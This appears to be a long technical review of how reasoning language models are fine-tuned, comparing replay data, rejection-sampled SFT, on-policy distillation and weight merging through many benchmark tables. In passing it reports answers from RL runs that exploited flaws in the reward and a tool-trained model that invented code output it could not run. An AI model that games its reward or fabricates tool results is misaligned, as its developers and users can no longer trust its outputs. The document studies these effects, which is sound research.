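A model's reasoning can also need protection when new data teach it a different way of solving problems. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasoned well in words, to run Python code while it worked, using examples written by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They then tested it with and without access to code on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

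| SFT data | Correct with code | Correct without code | Cut off without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
| Tool-use examples only | 53.5% | 34.1% | 44% |
| Tool-use and text-only examples | 53.0% | 49.0% | 19% |

Training on tool-use examples alone lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points when it couldn't run code. It still wrote programs, made up their output and continued from there until it ran out of tokens. Adding text-only solutions to the training data recovered 15 of the 20 points and lowered accuracy with code execution by only half a point.

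These solutions are also mathematics, so they are not general data in the usual sense. But the experiment shows that a model can lose an ability in the subject it is training on if the solutions in its training data all use the same approach. A developer who adds agent tasks to an R1-style mixture therefore has a reason to keep ordinary reasoning samples in it too. After Cheng and colleagues applied RL, the small model scored 58.5% on BeyondAIME without code, above its starting point, but remained 3.3 points below its starting point on AIME 2025. They report no scores for chat or instruction following.

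### General data of the right kind

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) shows that different kinds of "general data" have very different effects. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-8B-Base on several collections of ordinary answers without a separate reasoning section. The mixture contained 44,000 mathematics samples, 17,000 code samples and 89,000 samples of other text, so 59% of the samples were general.

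| SFT data | Samples | AIME 2024 | IFEval | MMLU-Redux | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100,000 | 42.5 | 76.5 | 84.7 | 43.7 |
| Code | 100,000 | 33.3 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 44.2 |
| Other text | 150,000 | 31.7 | 75.8 | 83.5 | 43.9 |
| Mixture | 150,000 | 44.2 | 77.1 | 84.1 | 46.5 |

Training on the broad text did not improve instruction following. A model trained only on that text scored lower on IFEval than one trained only on mathematics, and a model trained on the mixture scored about the same as both. ZTE had picked the broad text mainly for its length and depth of reasoning. When it added samples written specifically to practise following instructions, the IFEval score rose to 82.3%, close to the 82.6% of Alibaba's chat version of the model in non-thinking mode.

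Data from different domains also leaves out different skills. Models trained on mathematics data alone scored between 11% and 18% on LiveBench's language tests, depending on how ZTE chose the samples, compared with 46% for Alibaba's chat version. An average over many tests would hide much of this weakness, because the same models did better on mathematics.

Long reasoning traces seem to make the problem worse. In a second set of experiments, ZTE trained the same base model on 50,000 to 150,000 mathematics solutions with full reasoning traces and no general data. AIME 2024 scores reached between 36% and 57%, but IFEval scores stayed between 23% and 32%. Training on ordinary mathematics answers had given an IFEval score of 76.5%, so the subject matter can't be the main cause. The models may have learned to treat every request as a long problem to solve, though ZTE did not test this. ZTE then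 varied the shares of mathematics, code and science to find the best reasoning mixture, which leaves the effect of general data open.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Short runs of SFT on reasoning traces greatly improved performance in mathematics but gave small gains or losses on general tests, including IFEval and AlpacaEval.

### Where the general answers come from

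A developer can reuse the model's original training data, take answers from an older chat model, or have the current model write new ones.

Reusing a model's original training data takes little compute, and the data contain things the model might not produce reliably, such as rare facts. But most open models are released without them. Drayson could use Nemotron's data because Nvidia publishes them, while Thinking Machines had no access to Qwen3's. Kotha and Liang had to use substitutes when they fine-tuned Llama models, and these still helped. Original SFT data also predate any later RL, so training on them can move a model back towards its earlier behaviour.

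Data from an older chat model can add abilities that the RL checkpoint lacks, and DeepSeek and ByteDance both reused such data. This makes sense when the RL checkpoint writes poorly, because training on its own writing would preserve the flaws. However, the new model may also inherit the older model's weaknesses. Neither company compared this data source with others.

Training on new samples from the current model should disturb it least. Thinking Machines found that training Qwen3-8B on its own chat answers preserved its chat ability better than training it on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. The post gives no scores for this comparison, but the result agrees with the evidence on forgetting from the previous section. A developer who continues from a good chat model can sample replay data from it, but one who restarts from a base model needs answers from another source.

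The source of the reasoning data also affects general ability. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from an RL-tuned model, from Qwen3-14B, or from a mixture of the two. The model averaged 33.8% on 12 tests of general reasoning before this training, 34.9% after training on Qwen3-14B's answers, and 38.7% after training on the RL-tuned model's answers. Five different mixtures gave between 35.4% and 40.1%, and RL itself gave 43.8%.

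Much of the difference came from MMLU-Pro, where the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the model probably failed to state its choices in a format that could be scored. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the same model scored 42.1%, compared with 33.8% for the one trained on the RL-tuned model's answers.

Varying the style of the new data does not replace any of these sources. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) trained image-and-text models on tasks such as jigsaw puzzles. Training on a mixture of answers, half with reasoning and half without, was far less effective at preventing forgetting than SFT on answers from a GRPO run, even though the GRPO answers all had the same format.

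### Whether general answers should include reasoning

Many samples in general data contain only a final answer, and training on them can teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this problem in small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), models that stopped writing out their reasoning also became less capable.

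Long reasoning doesn't seem necessary. Among models that still reasoned on at least 90% of the new task's prompts, the second paper found no significant link between reasoning length and score. In the open model Olmo 3, for example, average reasoning on a summarisation task fell from 1,923 to 1,137 tokens while the score rose from 89.0 to 92.4. Length changed together with the amount of training, so this doesn't prove that shorter reasoning is harmless, but it suggests that a few sentences of planning, like those before R1's training poem, might be enough to keep a model reasoning.

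Another option is to mark the direct answers with a flag, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, so that the model learns when to reason. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that this separation is incomplete, because some of the reasoning moves into the visible answer in non-thinking mode. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 mathematics samples, a little over half with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and the rest with short solutions. In non-thinking mode, this model averaged 2,971 tokens per answer on MATH-500, compared with 430 for a model trained only on short solutions. It was also more accurate, at 77.4% against 53.1%.

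Three changes made the non-thinking answers shorter with little effect on accuracy:

- using different questions for the two kinds of sample
- raising the share of direct answers moderately
- training on reasoning first and adding direct answers in a second phase

With 20,000 samples, the two-phase order cut the average length of non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Alibaba used the same order for Qwen3.

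For a mixture like R1's, then, including reasoning for general tasks that benefit from planning is a sensible precaution, while direct answers are fine for greetings and simple questions. ByteDance's finding that too much data without reasoning hindered exploration in later RL is another argument against omitting reasoning everywhere. Including it makes samples longer, but this also raises general data's small share of the tokens.

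### Whether more general data lowers peak reasoning

Alibaba accepted a small loss in mathematics and coding to make Qwen3 more versatile, but the experiments give little evidence that adding direct answers or general data necessarily causes such a loss. Wang and colleagues compared their mixed model with one trained on 80,000 reasoning samples. In thinking mode, the mixed model scored 86.1% on MATH-500, compared with 86.7% for the reasoning model, and 29.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.3%. The AIME difference is little more than one problem. The mixed model was also trained on only about 44,000 reasoning samples, which may explain any real loss. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) reports no loss, with 58.0% accuracy both for a mixture of long and short solutions and for long solutions alone, and 44.8% for short solutions alone.

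In both experiments, the short answers were also for reasoning problems, so the results show only that direct answers don't have to displace long reasoning. ZTE's mixture is better evidence about other subjects, at least for models without a separate reasoning section. It had fewer than half as many mathematics samples as the mathematics collection, but the model trained on it scored slightly higher on AIME 2024.

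General data can even improve the new skill. Kotha and Liang trained small models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. They kept the total number of steps fixed and varied ρ during fine-tuning. The best replay fraction had the same effect on the target loss as 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Replay helped most when the target material had been rare in pretraining. When the model had already seen three quarters of it during pretraining, replay did not help and sometimes did harm.

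They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites. Adding general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points, from 32.9%. The general data may help by steadying the first few updates or by keeping the model from overfitting to a small dataset. R1's reasoning dataset is large, at 600,000 samples, so the benefit there would probably be smaller.

The drawbacks of mixing in general data also depend on whether they replace reasoning data. If they are added to a fixed set of new reasoning samples, the number of training steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the general share of tokens. At R1's share of 6%, this means about 6% more training and no loss of reasoning samples. With a fixed training budget, every general token displaces a reasoning token, so a large general share could hurt reasoning. Developers have chosen very different shares. The fusion stage described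 in *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025), for a model that handles images and text, used about 90% direct answers to general prompts and 10% reasoning selected from the model's own output.

None of these experiments varies only the share of general data in an R1-style mixture. The best-controlled sweep, by Thinking Machines, used company documents as the new data, and Wang and colleagues used only mathematics. Testing whether DeepSeek's 22% was a good choice would require fine-tuning the same base model several times, with the same reasoning samples and training settings but a different amount of general data each time.

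## Combining specialist models: rejection-sampled data or on-policy distillation

DeepSeek sampled R1's reasoning data from a single RL checkpoint and reused an older chat model's data for most general tasks. Many developers now train several RL models, each for one domain such as mathematics, coding agents or ordinary conversation, and then combine these specialists into one model. This way, the general answers in the final fine-tuning data can also come from a model that RL has improved at general tasks.

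According to StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), training one model on many domains at once often weakens its skill in each of them, but keeping a separate model for every domain is too expensive. StepFun therefore alternates between training specialists and merging them into a general model. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that specialists also let teams work in parallel, because each one can have its own prompts, rewards and RL algorithm.

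Developers can merge specialists by further training in two main ways. In the first, which extends the R1 recipe, the specialists generate answers, the developer filters them, and a student model is trained by SFT on those that remain. In the second, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the specialists supply target probabilities for each token.

### Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers

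DeepSeek used the first method for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. It trained specialists for areas such as code and mathematics with SFT and RL, then used rejection sampling to select good answers from them. An older chat model wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. The student started from V3-Base and was trained on about 1.5 million examples in all. Step 3.5 Flash, which has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion for each token, also learned from its specialists by SFT.

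Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* gives more detail. Microsoft trained three specialists: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for coding agents and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. During the RL runs, it had already developed a way to move a specialist's skills into fresh weights. It collected answers the model had written during RL and used them to fine-tune a "mid-trained" checkpoint, one that had finished pretraining and some further training on technical text. It then continued RL from the new model. This let Microsoft recover from collapsed RL runs, switch to newer base models and remove answers that exploited flaws in the reward.

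Microsoft's experiments with this procedure bear on several choices in the R1 recipe:

- About a million reasoning samples were enough for the new model to match its teacher. Much larger sets added little and risked narrowing the range of answers, leaving less for later RL to explore.
- Samples from several late checkpoints worked better than samples from the final checkpoint alone, at least once RL resumed. Samples from very early checkpoints made the model worse.
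- For a fixed number of tokens, more prompts helped more than more answers per prompt.
- Choosing answers at random worked better than choosing the shortest ones.
- The model could forget how to handle long texts, so Microsoft mixed in some of its mid-training data before lengthening the answers in RL.

R1's data came from one checkpoint, and the result on late checkpoints suggests that using several might improve it. Microsoft AI suggests that several strong checkpoints provide more varied solutions. Reusing answers from the RL run also avoids having to generate new ones.

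To merge the three specialists, Microsoft applied the same procedure to all of them. For the two technical specialists, it kept several correct answers per prompt and removed only those with badly degraded reasoning. For the helpfulness and safety specialist, it used language-model judges and simple rules to check correctness, style, structure and known faults. Microsoft then trained the student on the combined data for four epochs.

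| Data | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Agent tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

R1's data had a similar imbalance. Microsoft found that balancing the mixture by number of samples was important, and that the small token share did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. A short final RL stage then improved safety and style and reduced the model's refusals of harmless requests. Reasoning slowly got worse during this stage unless the training data included some science and coding problems, another example of replay preserving the skill it covers.

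### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

SFT on a specialist's answers trains the student only in situations that the specialist reached. When the student works alone, its own earlier outputs determine the situations it reaches. For example, a coding agent that opens the wrong file may end up in a situation that never occurs in the specialist's successful attempts. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

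On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations it actually reaches:

1. The developer draws a prompt with a label for its domain.
2. The student writes an answer. If the task needs tools, it carries out its actions in a live environment and continues from the results.
3. The specialist for that domain reads the student's answer and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It doesn't have to write anything.
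4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The loss, averaged over the student's answers, is

L = Σ w_d · average over t of KL(π_student(· | sₜ) ‖ π_d(· | sₜ))

where the sum runs over domains, w_d is the weight of domain d, π_d is that domain's specialist, and sₜ is everything the student has read and written before token t. This is reverse KL, with the specialist as the target.

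Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The reverse KL at that position is 0.51, and training shifts the student towards the first token. RL with a verifier would give the whole answer a single reward, but on-policy distillation gives feedback at each token. It also needs no verifier once the specialists are trained.

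According to Xie and colleagues, the developers of three Chinese open models, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, all used multi-teacher on-policy distillation. DeepSeek had therefore moved away from the SFT method it used for V3. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers and Kimi K3 had nine, divided by domain and by how long the model should reason. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 in several successive RL stages and used the method instead to restore abilities that later stages had weakened, with strong intermediate checkpoints as teachers.

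### The case against SFT

In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT, 2026), Kuaishou's coding team argues for on-policy distillation. The team trained five specialists, covering software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. It says that SFT on one domain after another and merging the models' weights both cause a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. For SFT, it attributes the effect to exposure bias.

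However, KwaiKAT gives no scores that compare SFT with on-policy distillation. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of bug fixing in real software projects. That was second among the five models tested, behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, but the result reflects the whole training pipeline. The team also started with SFT on the specialists' answers, because pure on-policy distillation was unstable on long tasks. On-policy distillation has a mismatch of its own, because the student can drift into situations that a specialist would never reach, where the specialist's probabilities become unreliable. To limit this, the team compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each position. It reduced the weight of positions with little overlap and stopped training on the rest of an answer if the overlap stayed low.

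Gao and colleagues provide the numbers that the Kuaishou report lacks. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B-Base, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and instruction following. They then used RL to train the fine-tuned model into one specialist per domain, and tried several ways of combining the three. The last column shows how much of the specialists' average gain over the starting model each method recovered.

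| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 23.4 | 19.2 | 36.9 | 26.5 | 12.6% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 35.6% |
| RL on all three domains at once | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 | 49.3% |
| Best merge of weights | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 71.7% |
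| Open-MOPD | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 83.4% |
| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 | 100% |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning averaged only 12.6% because its instruction-following score fell 4.6 points below the starting model's. In mathematics, it recovered 87% of the gain, more than any other merged model. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers built or tuned this baseline, so the drop in instruction following could come from the mixture of data or the training settings.

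Plain on-policy distillation also had trouble with instruction following. Instruction prompts made up 20.3% of the prompts, but their answers supplied only 0.99% of the tokens, because they averaged 409 tokens each, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. The researchers fixed this by weighting the tokens so that each domain counted equally, which multiplied the loss on each instruction token by 32.7. Instruction following improved by 3.9 points, and the average score by 1.2.

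The full Open-MOPD method also gives more weight to domains where the student is still far from its teacher, and recalculates the student's probabilities before each of several updates on the same answers. The final version also used larger batches of answers, which account for some of the rise in recovery from 35.6% to 83.4%. Plain distillation with those larger batches scored 29.3, a recovery of about 54%, so the method's own contribution is closer to 29 percentage points than 48.

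Disagreement among the specialists was apparently not the main problem. When all three scored the same text, the highest probability given to a token was more than 2.7 times the lowest for only 0.62% of tokens. Excluding the tokens with the most disagreement from training made the student slightly worse.

### A comparison with separate tuning

Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University suspected that earlier studies had compared on-policy distillation with badly tuned SFT. They ran a larger experiment with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, a Qwen3.5 model and Mistral's Ministral 3. They used RL to train two sets of specialists from each model. The mixed set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The agent set covered database queries, household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and shopping on a simulated website (WebShop).

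They then merged each set in four ways, starting the student from the same checkpoint as its teachers:

- **SFT**: the student learns to reproduce the specialists' successful answers.
- **Soft distillation**: the student reads the same answers but learns the specialist's probabilities for every possible next token.
- **Offline on-policy distillation**: the student writes its own responses, but on tasks with several turns, each response continues from a recorded history instead of its own earlier actions.
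- **Full on-policy distillation**: the student completes the whole task in a live environment.

All four methods used the same prompts, with at most one successful specialist answer for each. The researchers tried up to five learning rates for every combination of method, model and set of specialists, for as many as 160 configurations. They trained for five epochs and repeated the chosen configuration with three random seeds. On Qwen3-8B, changing only the learning rate moved the validation score for SFT by up to 11.3 points.

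They tested the merged models on eleven benchmarks. In the next table, "Gain recovered" is the student's total improvement on the tasks its teachers covered, divided by the total improvement of the best specialist on each task. "Other tasks" is the average change in points on the remaining benchmarks.

| Student and specialists | Gain recovered: SFT | Gain recovered: on-policy | Other tasks: SFT | Other tasks: on-policy |
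|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed | 94.7% | 96.9% | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, agents | 98.3% | 96.8% | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| Ministral 3B, mixed | 95.5% | 97.0% | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Ministral 3B, agents | 95.1% | 97.9% | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mixed | 98.6% | 97.8% | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, agents | 96.4% | 95.9% | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 98.2% | 97.9% | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, agents | 99.0% | 99.3% | −2.0 | +0.6 |

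SFT and on-policy distillation each recovered about 97% of the specialists' gains on average, and neither was consistently ahead. This is good evidence that rejection-sampled data can transfer the skills as well as on-policy training does when the specialists being combined are the same size.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why exposure bias need not be a serious problem here. The student has the same architecture and starting weights as each specialist, so it can in principle copy any one of them exactly. If the KL divergence between the student's and a specialist's distributions over complete attempts is at most L, their success rates differ by at most √(L/2). A student that fits the specialist's recorded attempts closely enough will therefore succeed about as often as the specialist when it generates its own. Like the similar bound in the theory section, this one is loose for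 long answers. It also doesn't guarantee that one student can copy all the specialists at once, though the experiments suggest that it nearly can.

### Training cost

On-policy distillation used far more compute than SFT. For Qwen3-8B, a full run on the mixed set took 383 GPU hours, compared with 26 for SFT (14.8 times as many). On the agent set, it took 416 hours, compared with 18 (23.1 times as many). Generating the student's answers and waiting for the environment to respond took most of the time, while the specialists' scoring took less than 3%.

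These ratios exclude the compute used to generate the specialists' answers for SFT, which was about 14 GPU hours for the mixed set and 45 for the agent set. Counting it for a single SFT run lowers the ratios to about 9.7 and 6.6. But a developer can reuse one batch of answers for many SFT runs, whereas on-policy distillation needs new answers for every run. Over five full-length runs to find a good learning rate, the ratios would be about 13 and 15. Collecting the answers first also means that the SFT run doesn't need live environments, which are difficult to operate at scale.

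### Abilities outside the specialists' domains

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation kept more of the abilities that the specialists did not cover than SFT did in six of eight comparisons. The average change was −2.5 points for on-policy distillation and −3.6 for SFT. On Qwen3-8B the difference was larger, at 2.2 points for the mixed set and 2.6 for the agent set. Scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.6 points between seeds, so these two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. SFT retained more in the other two comparisons, both on smaller models, so the advantage is not dependable. Xie and colleagues describe the two methods as similar at keeping these abilities, which their results only partly support.

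An average can also hide a large loss on one benchmark. When Qwen3.5-4B learned from the agent specialists, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 68.1% to 48.7% with SFT and to 53.3% with on-policy distillation, so training on the student's own answers prevented only a small part of the loss. Instruction following barely changed, and scores on science questions rose slightly. RL on all three agent tasks at once left the AIME score at 67.4%, which shows that the model could learn the tasks without losing much of its mathematical ability.

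Better settings might reduce the loss under SFT. The researchers chose each learning rate and checkpoint by accuracy on the specialists' tasks, without considering other abilities. Joshi and colleagues showed that choosing this way can make SFT seem to cause much more forgetting than it has to. The mixtures also contained no general data as replay. A developer following the R1 recipe would include some and probably see smaller losses than those in the table.

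None of the eleven benchmarks tests open-ended writing or conversation. For the mixed set, the "other tasks" were science questions, MMLU-Pro, household tasks and shopping. The results therefore don't show whether the 2-point advantage of on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B would extend to everyday requests.

The size of the loss also depended on factors other than which model wrote the answers. Soft distillation, which uses the specialists' full probabilities on their own text, lost 4.0 points on average, slightly more than SFT. Offline on-policy distillation lost 3.3 points, even though the student wrote all the responses. Full on-policy distillation lost the least of the four methods but changed the length of Qwen3-8B's answers the most.

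### Rerunning published comparisons

Xie and colleagues reran four published comparisons to check whether poor SFT baselines explained the earlier results. One was Open-MOPD. The other three, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, each trained a small student from one larger teacher. SKD covered school mathematics, TCOD covered household tasks in ALFWorld, and ReOPD covered harder mathematics with access to Python. For the reruns, Xie and colleagues used SFT on answers that had passed a check and chose the learning rate separately.

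| Comparison | Published: SFT | Published: on-policy | Rerun: SFT | Rerun: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation's lead over SFT fell from 5.5–34.3 points to 0.1–2.8 points. Much of the drop came from fixing ordinary faults in the SFT baselines. SKD's released code trained the SFT model to reproduce the prompts as well as the answers, and used the same learning rate for both methods. TCOD's training framework by default computed the SFT loss on only the last message of each household task. When the researchers trained on every action instead, their first attempt at SFT scored 65.7%.

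The published SFT score in the Open-MOPD row belongs to the starting model, which was not trained on the specialists' answers, so the original 5.5-point difference does not compare two ways of merging the specialists. The rejection-sampling baseline, which scored 26.5%, is a fairer reference. The rerun scored 32.1%, close to the specialists' 32.5% in the same tests. Its instruction-following score was 46.4%, well above the starting model's, so the original baseline's collapse in instruction following was avoidable. On-policy distillation still led by 2.6 points on instruction following, while SFT was slightly ahead in mathematics and code.

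These reruns probably favour SFT a little. For Open-MOPD, the researchers chose the SFT settings on the same benchmarks they reported, but kept the published learning rate for on-policy distillation. Their main experiment, which used separate validation data, is stronger evidence.

### Removing the filter

The main experiment also tested the effect of removing the check for correct answers. Without it, SFT on Qwen3-8B recovered 6.5 percentage points less of the specialists' gains on the mixed set and 7.0 points less on the agent set. Soft distillation lost 3.0 and 3.6 points, and the two on-policy methods lost 0.5 to 1.6. This makes sense because SFT trains the model to copy every token of a failed attempt, whereas in on-policy distillation the filter affects only the choice of prompts.

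In Microsoft AI's experiments, by contrast, answers with wrong results were about as useful as successful ones, and it restricted the data to successful answers mainly because it had more than enough of them. One possible reason for the difference is that Microsoft continued with RL after SFT, which could correct bad habits the student had copied. The skills also differed. A mathematical solution with a wrong result may still contain a lot of sound reasoning, but a failed attempt at a shopping or household task may teach the student actions that don't help complete it. Neither team tested these explanations.

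In the four reruns, filtering raised scores by 7.0 points for Open-MOPD, 4.4 for TCOD and 0.6 for ReOPD, but lowered them by 0.8 for SKD. In the SKD rerun, the filter dropped every problem the teacher had failed to solve, without resampling, so the student trained on fewer problems. The Open-MOPD gain also includes the effects of changes to the training data and training length.

### Larger teachers

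The two methods produced very different results when the specialists were larger than the student. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using specialists made from Qwen3-8B. The percentages of gain recovered use the larger specialists' scores as the target, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

| | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain recovered, mixed set | 92.5% | 77.4% |
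| Gain recovered, agent set | 99.3% | 73.3% |
| Change on other tasks, mixed set | −9.2 | −2.3 |
| Change on other tasks, agent set | −14.8 | −3.3 |

SFT transferred much more of the skill but did far more damage to the student's other abilities. A small model seldom writes solutions like a larger model's, so on-policy distillation gives it few chances to learn them. SFT puts those solutions directly in the training data, but they may be very unlike what the student would normally write. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on R1's answers.

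Developers who fine-tune small models on a large model's samples can therefore expect a sharper trade-off than those who merge specialists of equal size. R1's own SFT stage is closer to the equal-sized case, because Dev2 and V3-Base have the same architecture.

### Merging the weights directly

If all the specialists started from the same checkpoint, a developer can combine them without any further training. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, the merged weights are

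θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ c_d (θ_d − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, θ_d is the specialist for domain d, and c_d sets how much of that specialist's change to add. Some variants first discard small changes or resolve cases where two specialists moved the same weight in opposite directions.

The next table compares the main options in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, averaged over the four models and two sets of specialists.

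| Method | Gain recovered | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RL on all domains at once | 98.6% | −1.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4% | −2.5 |
| SFT | 97.0% | −3.6 |
| Merging weights | 92.3% | −2.7 |

Merging worked best with the largest model, Qwen3-8B, where it recovered 99.0% of the gains on average. Other abilities changed by −1.1 points on the mixed set and +0.7 on the agent set, both better than with SFT. On Qwen3-1.7B, merging recovered 87.3% of the gains. Merging was less reliable when the specialists' skills overlapped. Average recovery was 96.6% for the mixed set and 87.9% for the agent set, and the worst result was 77.6%, for Ministral with the agent specialists. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a well-chosen merge beat plain on-policy distillation.

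The calculation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but finding good coefficients takes longer. For Ministral, the researchers tried 64 configurations on the agent set. Small changes to the coefficients can ruin the result. In one search on Qwen3-8B, raising the mathematics specialist's coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6 changed the mathematics result from 83% recovery to a loss larger than the specialist's gain, while instruction following hardly changed.

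Joint RL had the best averages on both measures. The main reason to train specialists anyway is that a team that improves its coding rewards can retrain only the coding specialist and merge again, whereas a joint run might need retuning in every domain. The experiments also went no further than 8 billion parameters and three specialists, and combining ten domains in one RL run of a much larger model could be considerably harder.

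## Side effects that a check for correct answers misses

A correctness check compares an answer's final result with a reference or runs its code on tests. It doesn't test whether a model trained on the accepted answers will keep to a word limit, refuse to help with a crime or get an obscure fact right. Tests of released models show how such behaviour differs before and after training on reasoning, but they seldom show which part of the training changed it. Smaller experiments can isolate a cause, because researchers deliberately give one model a trait and then try to filter that trait out of the data used to train the next.

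### Instruction following in released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and the model each was trained from. The table shows scores for six of these pairs, before and after the reasoning training.

| Starting model | Reasoning model | Method | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 8.9 → 57.3 | 32.2 → 46.3 |
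| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | 12.0 → 67.8 | 80.0 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker2-32B | SFT | 16.7 → 76.3 | 79.1 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO-32B | SFT | 16.7 → 56.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-7B | RL | 3.3 → 15.7 | 47.4 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 10.7 → 57.0 | 83.8 → 59.8 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RL mostly preserves general abilities, while SFT on reasoning traces often damages them. The pairs in the table fit this pattern only loosely. LIMO-32B lost 3 points on IFEval after SFT, while DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 after RL. SimpleRL-7B kept its IFEval score but improved much less at mathematics than the SFT models.

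Whether instruction following appears to improve or decline depends on the starting model. R1's 7-billion-parameter distilled model appears to have improved, but it started from a base model specialised in mathematics that was poor at following instructions. The four SFT-trained models of this size in the study all finished between 40% and 48% on IFEval, whether they had started at 32% or 80%.

Some of the decline probably comes from the scoring. In the same tests, Qwen3-14B scored 90.5% on IFEval in non-thinking mode and 42.9% in thinking mode, with identical weights. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 85.0% in thinking mode in Alibaba's own tests, so the software Huan and colleagues used may have counted the reasoning as part of the answer or cut long outputs short. A result on HaluEval, which asks models to tell factual text from invented text, also suggests a scoring problem. OpenThinker2-7B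 scored 0.1%, although guessing would get about half of such questions right.

Reasoning seems to make models worse at following instructions, even when researchers grade only the final answer. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), asking models to reason step by step lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues added instructions to mathematics problems and found that models trained on long reasoning, by SFT or RL, often followed the instructions less well, especially in longer outputs. Simple interventions partly restored instruction-following but made the reasoning worse.

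### A controlled comparison on mathematics

Huan and colleagues also ran an experiment that removes some of these confounds. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems for SFT and RL. For SFT, they generated solutions with the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long reasoning and another on solutions generated in non-thinking mode.

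| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

Training on mathematics improved performance on science and planning with every method, but only RL also improved programming. The non-thinking SFT model's instruction-following score fell as much as the other SFT model's, so the drop isn't just an effect of scoring long reasoning.

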